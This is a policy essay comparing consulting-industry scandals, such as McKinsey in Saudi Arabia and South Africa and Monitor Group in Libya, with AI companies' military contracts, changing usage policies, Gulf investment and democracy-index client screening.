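# What consulting industry scandals suggest about AI companies serving governments and repressive clients

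## What consultants and AI companies sell to governments

Governments buy much of their expertise from outside. Advisory firms such as McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain & Company sell them advice and staff time, as do the consulting arms of the big accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The companies building the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, now sell to defence ministries too, and some do business with undemocratic states. Companies in both industries write rules about whom they will serve and for what purpose. The advisory firms have a longer record, including many cases where their rules failed, which offers some guide to how well the AI companies' rules will work.

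McKinsey does not serve defence, intelligence, justice or police institutions in non-democratic countries, apart from some aid and humanitarian work. It introduced its present framework for judging clients in 2019, and *McKinsey Reveals Management Issues in Rejecting Top Partner's Bid for Reelection* (Schneider, 2021) dates the rule to the tenure of Kevin Sneader, who led the firm from 2018 to 2021. McKinsey's work for such states was already news by the time it adopted the rule. In October 2018 the New York Times described a nine-page McKinsey report that identified people driving online criticism of Saudi economic policy. Some of them were later arrested or lost their social-media accounts, according to BusinessLIVE's *McKinsey 'horrified' its report on Saudi Arabia's policies used* (2018). That December the Times published a longer investigation based on interviews with 40 current and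 former employees. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *McKinsey help raise stature of authoritarian govts. worldwide* reproduces part of it.

McKinsey disputes some of what this sequence implies. It says it had client policies long before 2019, and *McKinsey boss Kevin Sneader backs firm as a force for good* recounts an interview in which Sneader said the firm had already turned down the Saudi justice, interior and defence ministries. McKinsey also said it meant the report for internal use, and nobody has shown publicly how the Saudi authorities got it, if they did. The 2019 rule probably would not have prevented the report, which was about public reaction to economic policy and involved no police client.

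### How an advisory firm works

A partner is a senior owner of the firm who wins clients, runs the work and shares the profit. The firm organizes its work into engagements, each of which is one job for one client, with its own team and scope. Suppose a transport ministry wants to restructure a state railway. A partner writes a proposal, and a small team spends weeks or months interviewing officials and working through the ministry's data. The ministry then receives a set of recommendations and a bill, which usually depends on how many people worked on the job and for how long.

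Much of the money comes from follow-on work. The team that wrote the railway plan already knows the officials and the data, so its firm has an advantage in bidding to carry out the plan, and perhaps later to review it. McKinsey ran 137 projects in Saudi Arabia in 2016 alone, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023). The University of Bristol's *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector* recommends procurement rules to limit repeat business, and changes to pay and promotion that would discourage consultants from over-selling.

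Schneider describes McKinsey's senior partners as each managing their own book of business and choosing their own clients, so that the firm resembles many solo practices under a common brand. The partners also assess each project against the client-acceptance policy, the firm's written rules on which clients and jobs it will take, so the first person to apply the rules is often someone who would earn from breaking them. A risk committee of senior leaders decides the cases that ordinary review cannot settle.

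### What AI companies sell to states

The simplest product is a chatbot subscription, which officials use much as any office worker would. The Pentagon runs a portal for such chatbots. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026.

With programming access, the customer's own software sends requests to the model and uses the replies, so the model becomes part of another system. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and described several such arrangements (CDAO, 2025). Military commands could reach models through an Army workspace powered by another company, Ask Sage. Other users would find models inside existing platforms, including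 the Maven Smart System. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Army has relied on Maven to help it identify and choose potential targets. The same model may therefore summarise memos in one office and help sort targets in another.

In a classified deployment, a model runs on a government's secret networks, where the supplier may see little or nothing of how it is used. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found that by March 2026 the Pentagon had certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems. US forces reportedly used Claude in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro, and a dispute followed over whether Anthropic could forbid certain military uses. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to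 move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Governments can also ask for a different model from the one the public gets. A model's refusal is its declining a request because of how its maker trained or configured it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records the Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Consulting contracts have no real equivalent, because a ministry can hire a more pliable consultant but cannot specify the consultant's scruples in a tender.

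Some suppliers also provide embedded engineers, employees who work inside the client to adapt a model to its tasks. This is the form of AI business that most resembles a consulting engagement. The 2025 Pentagon awards were for the companies' "technology and talent", which suggests that the department wanted their staff's expertise along with the software. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the contracts show a close relationship between the military and all four companies.

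National data centres tie a supplier to a state for longer than online access does, because the supplier can cancel a login in a minute but cannot withdraw as quickly from buildings, chips and a power supply on the client's soil. The state hosts the computing site, and often helps pay for it, to have AI capacity on its own territory. One example is OpenAI's Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025 with the Emirati firm G42.

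Finally, a state may own part of the supplier. The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in 2025, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024. There is little evidence about this in the consulting record, at least for the large strategy firms, because their partners own them. A McKinsey partner might fear losing the Saudi state as a client, but never had to deal with it as a shareholder.

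### How the two industries are converging

*From advisor to infrastructure*, a 2026 paper by Baranov and Weatherburn on a century of consulting ethics, argues that the large consulting firms began as something like occasional auditors, making short visits and passing on advice, and have since become more like software companies, "encoded as a service into the infrastructure of clients". This generalises about an industry worth roughly $1 trillion a year, and firms still do short strategy jobs, but it fits a good deal of government work. Megatrends Afrika (2023) found BCG adjusting Morocco's social security system and playing a major role in managing Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, while more than 20 Western consulting firms were key players in the cybersecurity of the Arab Gulf states.

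AI companies have been approaching the same position from the software side. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a services firm with the investors Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a typical engagement, which starts with a small team working out with the customer where Claude could have the most effect. Engineers then build systems around the customer's operations and support them over the long term. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the venture as direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. The venture launched in July as Ode with Anthropic, with Singapore's state investor GIC among its backers (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). It has since bought a consultancy, according to *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys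 Consultancy* (Hornstein).

Anthropic and the London private equity firm Hg plan a European consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (2026). HgCapital Trust's *Hg invests in new AI venture alongside Anthropic* confirms that the consultancy will place engineers with its customers. OpenAI formed a similar joint venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company, in May, according to *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

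Consultancies increasingly present themselves as technology firms (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture*). Accenture, Deloitte and PwC belong to Anthropic's partner network and install Claude for large clients, so they both distribute Anthropic's products and compete with it.

Going by their announcements, these ventures do not sell to defence ministries. Anthropic names community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as intended customers, and its Pentagon work came through separate contracts. Consulting and AI companies increasingly work in the same way, with the supplier's people learning the client's business from inside and leaving behind something the client comes to depend on. Baranov and Weatherburn argue that ethical scrutiny of consulting has usually followed scandal, which is too late once a supplier is part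 of how states make decisions, so it belongs in ordinary governance. But Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi, in *Governing public sector use of external management consultancy*, judge that efforts to govern consulting have a mixed record, and they take the persistence of public scandals as a sign that better procurement and higher professional standards are not enough.

### Where a model differs from advice

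An advisory firm delivers its work once. During the engagement, its team sees the client up close and knows roughly what the work is for. Afterwards, the firm has almost no say in how the client uses the work, so most of its control has to come from deciding whether to take the job.

A government can keep using an AI model after the supplier's engineers have left, run any number of copies at once, and use them for purposes nobody mentioned when the contract was signed. A consulting project to reform a pension system has a defined purpose that a risk committee can assess. An interior ministry that buys a general-purpose model for translation can use it on both hospital leaflets and intercepted messages, so the supplier learns much less from assessing the job in advance.

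An AI company may have means of control that no consultancy ever had. It can publish a usage policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with its models, and train the models to refuse some requests. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can also look for misuse and cut off offenders. The strength of these controls depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows. On a classified network, the company may be unable to see how the model is used. If customers can download the model, the company cannot recall it. An "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a government use the model for anything the law allows, can override the usage policy entirely.

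The public learned of McKinsey's work for authoritarian governments largely because consultants talked to reporters. When a model does the same work, there are no former employees to interview, and any logs of its use on a secret network stay with the government. But clients can impose silence on human advisers too. When a US Senate subcommittee demanded records of work in Saudi Arabia, BCG and McKinsey answered that handing them over would break Saudi law, The New Republic reported.

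### What makes a client repressive

A repressive client is a government body, or a company that a government controls, that uses its power to silence, spy on, imprison or harm people for their opinions or identity. Suppliers need a test that is easier to apply, and McKinsey uses a country score. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) is the latest edition of an annual ranking that scores countries from zero to ten. A McKinsey senior partner told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the firm does no work with defence agencies in countries scoring below six (testimony on openparliament.ca).

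A score of this kind measures how a country is governed, which is only loosely related to what a particular office will do with what it buys. An undemocratic state's health ministry may only want a vaccination plan. Its state oil company is a harder case, because the revenue keeps the rulers in power even though the company does no policing. The New Republic's *McKinsey's Dealings With Despots Are More Extensive Than We Knew* lists Qatar Petroleum and the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation among McKinsey's clients and treats them as proxies for their regimes. McKinsey's rule on defence and police bodies excludes neither company.

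The label can also reflect rivalry between states more than repression. *Consulting Firms Have Stumbled Into a Geopolitical Minefield* (Farrell and Newman, 2024) describes how senior Republicans in the United States wanted McKinsey banned from federal contracts over national security concerns about its work in China. McKinsey replied that, to its knowledge, China's central government had never been its client.

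Screening clients by democracy score lets elected governments through, but suppliers may still object to what those governments want. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Toh and Ayoub think such uses may breach the US Constitution and the laws of war. People who share that worry don't think an election should settle what a supplier must provide. The Pentagon says it should be free of any usage policy that limits lawful military applications. Whatever one thinks of these uses, its position has a serious principle behind it, because voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, whereas nobody elected the managers of an AI company. A supplier that calls an elected government's lawful request repressive is claiming to judge better than voters and courts, and sometimes it will be wrong.

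### The consulting cases

Some clients in the consulting scandals were not repressive. Several cases involve bribery or conflicts of interest, and they are relevant here because they test the same internal controls as the others.

| Firm | Client | Years | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Purdue Pharma, a US opioid maker | 2004–2019 | Advised on raising OxyContin sales while also advising the US drug regulator |
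| BCG | Angola's economy ministry and central bank | 2011–2017 | Paid agents who passed money to officials in return for contracts |
| McKinsey | Eskom and Transnet, South African state companies | 2012–2016 | A senior partner took part in bribing officials to win work |
| PwC Australia | Australian Treasury | Mid-2010s | A partner leaked confidential tax plans, which the firm used to win business |
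| McKinsey | Saudi Arabia (the firm says the report was internal) | 2015 | A report identified critics of the government, some of whom then faced reprisals |
| Bain & Company | South African Revenue Service | 2015–2017 | A restructuring weakened the tax authority |
| McKinsey | Rostec, a Russian state arms group | Reported 2022 | Worked for a Russian weapons maker while advising the Pentagon |
| McKinsey, BCG and others | Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund | Senate inquiry, 2023–2024 | Withheld records from US senators, citing Saudi law |
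| BCG | Gaza Humanitarian Foundation | 2024–2025 | Staff helped to plan an aid scheme near whose sites hundreds of people died seeking food |

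## Why firms take clients they once would have refused

The firms in these scandals usually started with work that most people would have defended at the time, such as an economic plan for a country coming out of sanctions. Follow-on work came next, first for the same ministry and then for a second one, and the firm opened a local office to staff it. A few years later the office might have sixty employees and only one client that mattered, so turning down a doubtful request could mean closing the office. The partner who had to answer that request also earned money from the account.

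Drift is a series of small steps towards a client or task that the firm would have refused at the start. Each new request differs only a little from work the firm has already accepted, which makes it awkward to object. Partners also justify going ahead with familiar arguments that the firm only advises, that it can do more good inside the country than outside, or that a rival would take the job anyway.

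### Monitor Group in Libya

Monitor Group's work for Muammar Gaddafi is unusually well documented because Libyan dissidents obtained some of the firm's internal papers and posted them online. Monitor was a consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose founders included several Harvard professors. The media scholar Melissa Aronczyk dates its Libyan work from 2004, when relations between Libya and the West were improving. In 2003 Libya had accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie and agreed to pay the victims' families, and the United States later opened an embassy in Tripoli (KUNC 2011).

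Monitor's respectable work for Gaddafi's government was a national economic strategy, but even that included some flattery. Harry Lewis, a Harvard computer scientist, later complained that Michael Porter, one of Monitor's founders, had taken money to write a report describing the government as a "popular" and "direct" democracy.

In 2006 Monitor took on a second contract, to "enhance international understanding and appreciation of Libya". McCauley, writing for a public relations newsletter, put the fee at $3 million, with up to $2.5 million more for expenses. Partway through, the client added the goal of presenting Gaddafi abroad as a thinker and intellectual. Monitor Group's *Project to Enhance the Profile of Libya and Muammar Qadhafi* (2007), the firm's summary for its client, records the addition without any sign of unease.

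Monitor's method was to fly in famous people to meet Gaddafi. By its own count, 12 people made 15 visits in a year. They included Francis Fukuyama, the political theorist, and Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official who briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about his trips. Monitor reported to the Libyans that its visitors had briefed US officials up to the president, and noted that Fukuyama had assigned Gaddafi's political tract, the *Green Book*, to students in Washington.

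By 2007, Monitor no longer kept its respectable economic work separate from the image project. The economic contract paid for three more academics to meet Gaddafi, among them the Harvard political scientist Robert Putnam, and Monitor wrote that the content of their visits also fed into the image project. According to Kumar's *Harvard Professor Says He Was Misled After Monitor Admits Lobbying Efforts*, Putnam said in 2011 that he would not have gone if he had known that a main purpose was to influence American opinion. Joseph Nye, who went on the same budget, said he did not feel misled.

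Monitor also proposed a biography of Gaddafi and later apologised for attempting it. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the firm also admitted contributing to the doctoral thesis of Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and called its involvement a mistake.

The work became a scandal in early 2011, when Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters. Monitor hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which concluded that Monitor should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 law that requires people to disclose efforts to influence American policy for a foreign government. Mark Fuller, the chief executive, resigned. Monitor stood by most of its work. Fuller's colleague Stephen Jennings said the firm had supported reform "during a period of genuine promise", according to Roll Call's *Monitor Group to Register Work Done for Libya, Gadhafi* (2011).

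Benjamin Barber, another of the visiting academics, argued that critics were rewriting history. He said the Bush administration was itself seeking new alliances in 2006 and 2007, and that people like him were "trying to work internally for change". Dirk Vandewalle, a historian of Libya, replied that few people who had watched Gaddafi over the years had any illusions about him, though many saw there was money to be made. Barber has a point about the economic strategy, which fitted American policy. His defence is much weaker for the image project, and it does not explain why Monitor failed to register. If Monitor had registered in 2006, Putnam could have looked up what the firm was doing before his visit.

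### McKinsey's move into government work

*When McKinsey Comes to Town* (2022), by the New York Times reporters Walt Bogdanich and Michael Forsythe, describes a similar shift over decades. In a Carnegie Council interview, Bogdanich said that McKinsey long avoided working for governments because it thought change was harder to achieve there than in companies. He said the firm decided to expand after competitors challenged its lead.

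This account is probably too simple, because McKinsey never refused governments on principle. Forsythe mentioned in the same interview that the firm advised the Eisenhower administration in the 1950s. Laleh Khalili, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, lists British Rail, the National Health Service and the Bank of England among McKinsey's clients soon after it opened a London office in 1959. Over time it did more government work and became willing to do it for a wider range of states.

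South Africa fits the pattern best. Bogdanich said that McKinsey's consultants arrived after apartheid with good intentions, excited to help a new government. Later they realised how profitable the state could be as a client, and they failed to vet local business partners who turned out to be corrupt. He called the result the worst scandal in the firm's history up to then.

McKinsey's structure made it easier to take on clients it once would have refused. Marvin Bower, who ran the firm for decades, modelled it on a law firm with highly autonomous regional offices. In China, most of the partners are Chinese. Forsythe suggested that this is how the firm came to hold a party a few miles from a detention camp for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, since local partners saw the trip as something the government wanted from companies. In Saudi Arabia, McKinsey became so entangled with the government that people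 nicknamed the planning ministry the "Ministry of McKinsey".

According to Khalili, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement first hired McKinsey under President Obama to help with a reorganisation. After Donald Trump took office, the project's aim became stopping illegal immigration, and McKinsey suggested spending less on food and medical care in detention centres. McKinsey disputed that account when it first appeared in 2019. When younger consultants objected to the work, the senior partner in charge emailed the whole firm to remind them who they worked for.

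McKinsey had agreed to a reorganisation, and because that contract already existed, nobody had to ask whether the firm would have accepted the new job if the agency had offered it separately. Someone who thinks elected governments should decide immigration policy will still see little wrong with the work, since Trump had campaigned on the issue and won.

McKinsey eventually tightened its rules under Kevin Sneader, and its partners then voted him out after one term. Bogdanich took the vote as a sign that the firm had little interest in changing, although the partners may have had other reasons.

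### Testing the excuses

"We only advise" is the weakest of the three arguments. Forsythe said that one McKinsey consultant after another described the firm as an accelerant that speeds up whatever the client is trying to do. Monitor promised to change how influential foreigners saw Libya, then reported that it had done so. A firm that charges $3 million a year for influence can't credibly claim it had none. The argument has some force for technical work far from the regime's core, since a consultant who plans hospital shifts bears little responsibility for what the police do.

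The claim that a firm can reform a government from inside is factual, so it should be possible to say what evidence would support it. The adviser would have to name in advance a change that outsiders could observe, such as the release of political prisoners or a court ruling against the government. The change would then have to follow the advice, outlast the contract, and be larger than in similar countries without advisers. Anyone judging the claim would also have to subtract whatever the firm did to make the rulers stronger or more respectable.

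The headline results in Monitor's summary of its work in Libya were better understanding of Libya abroad, kinder press coverage, better Libyan understanding of foreigners, and introductions to investors. None of these measures how the state treated Libyans. The Libyan-American Mohamed Eljahmi criticised the firm in WBUR's *Monitor Group Responds To Questions About Contract With Libya* (2011). His brother, a prominent dissident, had died after the regime imprisoned him for criticising Gaddafi. The largest improvement in Libya's conduct, the Lockerbie settlement, came before Monitor arrived. Libya might have been worse without the consultants, but nobody can show that, and the burden of proof is on the firm that was paid to bring about reform.

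Calvert Jones's *Adviser to the King* (2019), a study of the Gulf monarchies, is the closest thing to a direct test of whether foreign advisers improve authoritarian governments. Jones, a political scientist, combined fieldwork with three experiments and found that foreign experts tended to make rulers overconfident about shortcuts to building a modern state. In the experiments, expert involvement reduced public support for reform. The study concerns the quality and popularity of government, so it can't settle whether an adviser could reduce censorship or torture. There does not seem to be any good evidence that a consultancy has made a repressive state less repressive.

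When a firm says a rival would take the job if it refused, it is often right. McKinsey and BCG, for example, have both worked for Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince. But this excuses the job only if the rival would do about as much harm, which is doubtful in Monitor's case. Monitor recruited visitors to Libya through its own network, and its summary names only one person who declined. Libya was paying for those contacts, which most other firms did not have.

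The argument is stronger for AI models, which are easier to swap. Ma (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic in February 2026. Google, OpenAI and xAI already had Pentagon contracts as large as Anthropic's, so a refusal may only delay the use a company objects to. Still, it took the Pentagon until the autumn to get close to moving its classified work elsewhere.

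### How AI companies changed their military rules

Three leading AI companies loosened their rules on military work in the 13 months from January 2024 to February 2025. The first was OpenAI, whose usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024. The new version still banned using its service to develop weapons or harm people, but dropped the ban on "military and warfare". According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), OpenAI did not announce the change and at first said the rewrite was meant to make the page clearer and more readable.

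When pressed, OpenAI said that it wanted to pursue some national security work. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) quotes its example, a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help secure open-source software. OpenAI said it was unclear whether the old policy would have allowed that project. This is a reasonable objection to a blanket ban, which can block harmless work. Critics thought the new wording went much further than the example required. Heidy Khlaaf, an autonomous systems safety specialist, told The Intercept that the emphasis had moved from safety to legality. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, said it would be disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming not to be involved in weapons.

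In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and other weapons, to improve defences against drones. Within a year it had gone from banning military use to securing software, then to air defence. Each step is defensible on its own, and a consulting firm's drift tends to look the same from inside. OpenAI did publish an argument that democracies should lead in AI, but only in October 2024, nine months after it changed the policy.

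In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It dropped both pledges on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the change in a blog post that day. They cited global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together.

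In June 2024 Anthropic said it would make exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, letting them use its Claude models for some otherwise forbidden purposes, such as analysing foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. In November 2024 it joined the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. In June 2025 it announced national security versions of Claude that refuse less often when handling classified material.

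The argument that AI companies should help defend democracies is a serious one. China's armed forces are adopting AI whatever American companies do, and a supplier that refuses all military work leaves its own country worse defended. But the argument can justify almost anything a democratic government asks for, unless the company also says what it will refuse.

To judge whether a company sincerely changed its view, it helps to ask whether it gave its reasons openly, whether those reasons explain what it changed, and whether it kept its remaining limits even when that meant losing business. OpenAI was not very open about its January 2024 change. Google gave its reasons openly, but they do not explain why it dropped its surveillance pledge. Democracies can defend themselves without surveillance that violates international norms, so Google could have kept the pledge and still worked with the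 Pentagon. Anthropic's change was narrower, and in 2026 the company accepted the loss of federal business to keep two of its limits, so its change looks the most like a considered change of view. Even so, a sincere argument can also be convenient, and all three companies loosened their restrictions while the Pentagon was becoming a keener buyer.

### Gulf money

Anthropic's record on investors is harder to defend on the same grounds. In 2024 it declined Saudi investment, citing national security, but that same year a firm from the United Arab Emirates bought Anthropic shares that had belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That October Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published an essay arguing that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them.

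In a July 2025 message that soon leaked, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that the Middle East easily had $100 billion or more of capital, and that "without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He conceded that this would enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

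Anthropic's safeguard was to keep the Gulf investments "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage. Amodei doubted that this would fully work. An investor who might join the next funding round has some soft power even before it invests, which could make later requests harder to resist (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). The company is then in a position close to that of a consulting partner who hopes for the next contract. Amodei also blamed a "race to the bottom" among AI companies, several of which were pursuing data-centre deals in the Gulf.

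Gulf funds then invested in Anthropic. In September 2025 the company named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). MGX, which had already backed OpenAI, co-led a $30 billion round in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*. When Anthropic went public that November, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, counted MGX among the funds that gained most.

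In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) points out that a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026 warned against authoritarian control of AI without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. Anthropic could fairly answer that owning shares is different from controlling models, since an Emirati fund can make a profit without getting a surveillance tool. But Amodei's essay still counts against the investment, because money is part of what makes an authoritarian state powerful.

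Amodei doesn't suggest in the message that his view of Gulf governments had improved. He presents the decision as something Anthropic had to accept to stay competitive. That is drift as defined above, although Amodei described the process more candidly than any of the consultants did. Supporters can reply that a company worried about AI risk does more good at the frontier than behind it, and that this justifies enriching a few sovereign funds. This applies the "reform from inside" argument to an industry, so by the same test Anthropic would need to say in advance what its place at the frontier should achieve.

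### Partner pay and the cost of computing power

In a consultancy, the partner who depends on an account is under pressure to keep it, while colleagues elsewhere share the damage if the work goes wrong. The firm as a whole can usually afford to lose the client, because its main cost is staff and it can cut jobs.

An AI company has to buy or rent enormous amounts of computing power well before it knows what it will earn. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases from Anthropic's filing to go public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which presumably covers more than leases. Amodei said in February 2026 that even a slight miscalculation in this spending could sink the company, according to Fortune (2026).

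Military contracts do little to pay such bills. Anthropic's Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million, less than 2 per cent of the company's annualised revenue of $14 billion in early 2026. Investors were supplying tens of billions. It is therefore not so surprising that Anthropic held out against the Pentagon but gave way on Gulf money. The Pentagon could still hurt the company in other ways, such as by discouraging other customers, but Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself.

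A consultancy could reduce the pressure by paying partners less for revenue from risky clients. An AI company would gain little from changing how it pays its sales staff, because the chief executive is directly under pressure to raise capital. Voting rights offer some protection. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, so MGX cannot outvote them. But the founders still have to raise money, and the soft power that worried Amodei came from the hope of future investment.

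Anthropic may now need Gulf capital less. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, before its public offering, and that its operations were bringing in cash. It will still need more computing power than it has contracted for. But if it makes further concessions to Gulf governments, a shortage of other investors will be a less plausible explanation.

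## Screening the country and the institution

McKinsey's published policy requires its partners to assess every project, paid or unpaid, on five dimensions: country, institution, topic, individual and operational considerations. The firm does not publish how it weighs them. For the state railway described earlier, a partner would presumably ask how the country is governed, what the railway company does for the state, whether the advice could hurt anyone, who the officials are, and whether a team could do the work safely and legally. Robert Palter, who then led McKinsey's Canadian business, told MPs in March 2023 that the firm rejects any client that fails on one of the five. He also said that people independent of the team carry out a further check on the particular job (House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, *Evidence*, 2023).

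McKinsey rules out some work whatever its assessment finds. It will not serve tobacco companies or opioid makers, or help drug companies depart from the industry's pricing norms. It refuses makers of dual-use technology (products with both civilian and military uses) in "certain countries" that it doesn't name. It also refuses political parties, advocacy groups and legislatures. Because the ban on legislatures applies everywhere, McKinsey would have to turn away Denmark's parliament but could accept Saudi Arabia's economy ministry. The ban is presumably meant to keep the firm out of party politics rather than to avoid repression.

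McKinsey's most relevant rule bars work for police, defence and similar bodies in non-democratic countries, which the firm identifies by their Democracy Index scores. The rule applies only when both the country and the institution meet these criteria, so it allows work for a Saudi hospital or a French police force.

### Where the line falls

The index uses 60 questions about each country, grouped into elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Experts answer most of them, and opinion surveys supply the rest. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1. EIU scales each group to a score out of ten and averages the five, with a few penalties for serious failings such as unfair elections. It classifies countries above eight as full democracies, those between six and eight as flawed democracies, those between four and six as hybrid regimes, and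 those below four as authoritarian.

McKinsey's published policy gives no cut-off. The minimum score of six comes from Palter's testimony, in answer to a question about militaries, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same minimum applies to work for police, courts and intelligence agencies. The table applies three possible cut-offs to the 2025 scores of six countries.

| Country | 2025 score | Band | Police and army if the cut-off is 4 | If it is 6 | If it is 8 |
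|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.65 | Flawed democracy | Serve | Serve | Refuse |
| India | 6.96 | Flawed democracy | Serve | Serve | Refuse |
| Hungary | 6.58 | Flawed democracy | Serve | Serve | Refuse |
| Turkey | 4.26 | Hybrid regime | Serve | Refuse | Refuse |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.18 | Authoritarian | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.08 | Authoritarian | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

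Of the 167 countries and territories in the index, a cut-off of four would leave McKinsey free to advise the security services of 106. A cut-off of six leaves 74, and a cut-off of eight leaves 26. A cut-off of eight would have barred McKinsey from working for the Pentagon, because the United States has been rated a flawed democracy since 2016. Six is defensible because EIU uses it to separate democracies from other regimes, but it also lets the firm keep its most valuable defence client. McKinsey could change the cut-off without changing its published policy.

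Countries near the line can cross it for reasons that have nothing to do with their security forces. Romania scored 5.99 in 2024 and 6.11 in 2025, and EIU credits the rise to strong turnout at two national elections. Nine of the 60 questions concern participation. Half a mark on one of them adds 0.56 to that category and 0.11 to the overall score, nearly all of Romania's gain. On Palter's number, McKinsey would have had to refuse the defence ministry of Romania, a NATO member, on its 2024 score but could have accepted it on its 2025 score. Moldova fell below the line, from 6.04 to 5.86. McKinsey doesn't publish what it does with a project already under way when a country's score crosses the line.

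Ukraine scores 4.79, partly because it is at war. A cut-off of six stops McKinsey from advising the Ukrainian defence ministry on resisting the Russian invasion, unless the firm's risk leaders treat the work as international aid. Many supporters of strict screening would call that the wrong result.

An overall average can also hide a low score in the category most relevant to policing. In the 2024 index, Israel scored 7.80 overall but 5.59 for civil liberties, and Malaysia and Indonesia also scored above six overall and below six for civil liberties. The civil-liberties score would be a better measure for a firm that wanted to avoid helping police forces abuse people, although it would create its own borderline cases.

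The choice of index matters too. Canada's Library of Parliament (2024) compared three of the best-known indexes and cautioned that each depends on subjective decisions, so they can reach different conclusions about the same country. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, has for several years classed India and Hungary as electoral autocracies, which hold elections without the freedoms needed to make them fair. If McKinsey used V-Dem's categories, it could not work for the Indian police or the Hungarian army.

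### What the rule lets through

McKinsey keeps its client list secret, but it has had to declare possible conflicts of interest in five US bankruptcy cases since 2019. In each case, the firm checked the companies with an interest in the bankruptcy, and their affiliates, against its client records and told the court which ones matched. The Centre for Climate Reporting's *‘A little dirty’* (2024), an investigation with the Guardian, used these filings to identify state-linked clients in 19 countries.

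The clients in McKinsey's filings include two Chinese state oil companies, Sinopec and the China National Offshore Oil Corporation. McKinsey's United Arab Emirates office, its hub for much of the Middle East, earned at least 5 per cent of its 2023 revenue from the Saudi new-city project Neom and between 1 and 5 per cent from the state oil company Saudi Aramco. From the same filings, The New Republic highlighted the Russian banks Sberbank and VTB, the Russian gas company Gazprom, and the Emirates Group, which the Dubai government owns.

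McKinsey objects that the filings are a poor guide to its client work. Many are out of date, and it says it cautiously included organisations it had only pitched to and parent bodies with ties to clients. This objection weakens the Russian examples, because an entry for Sberbank does not show what McKinsey did or when. It weakens the Neom and Aramco examples much less, because their revenue figures are for 2023, four years after McKinsey introduced its framework.

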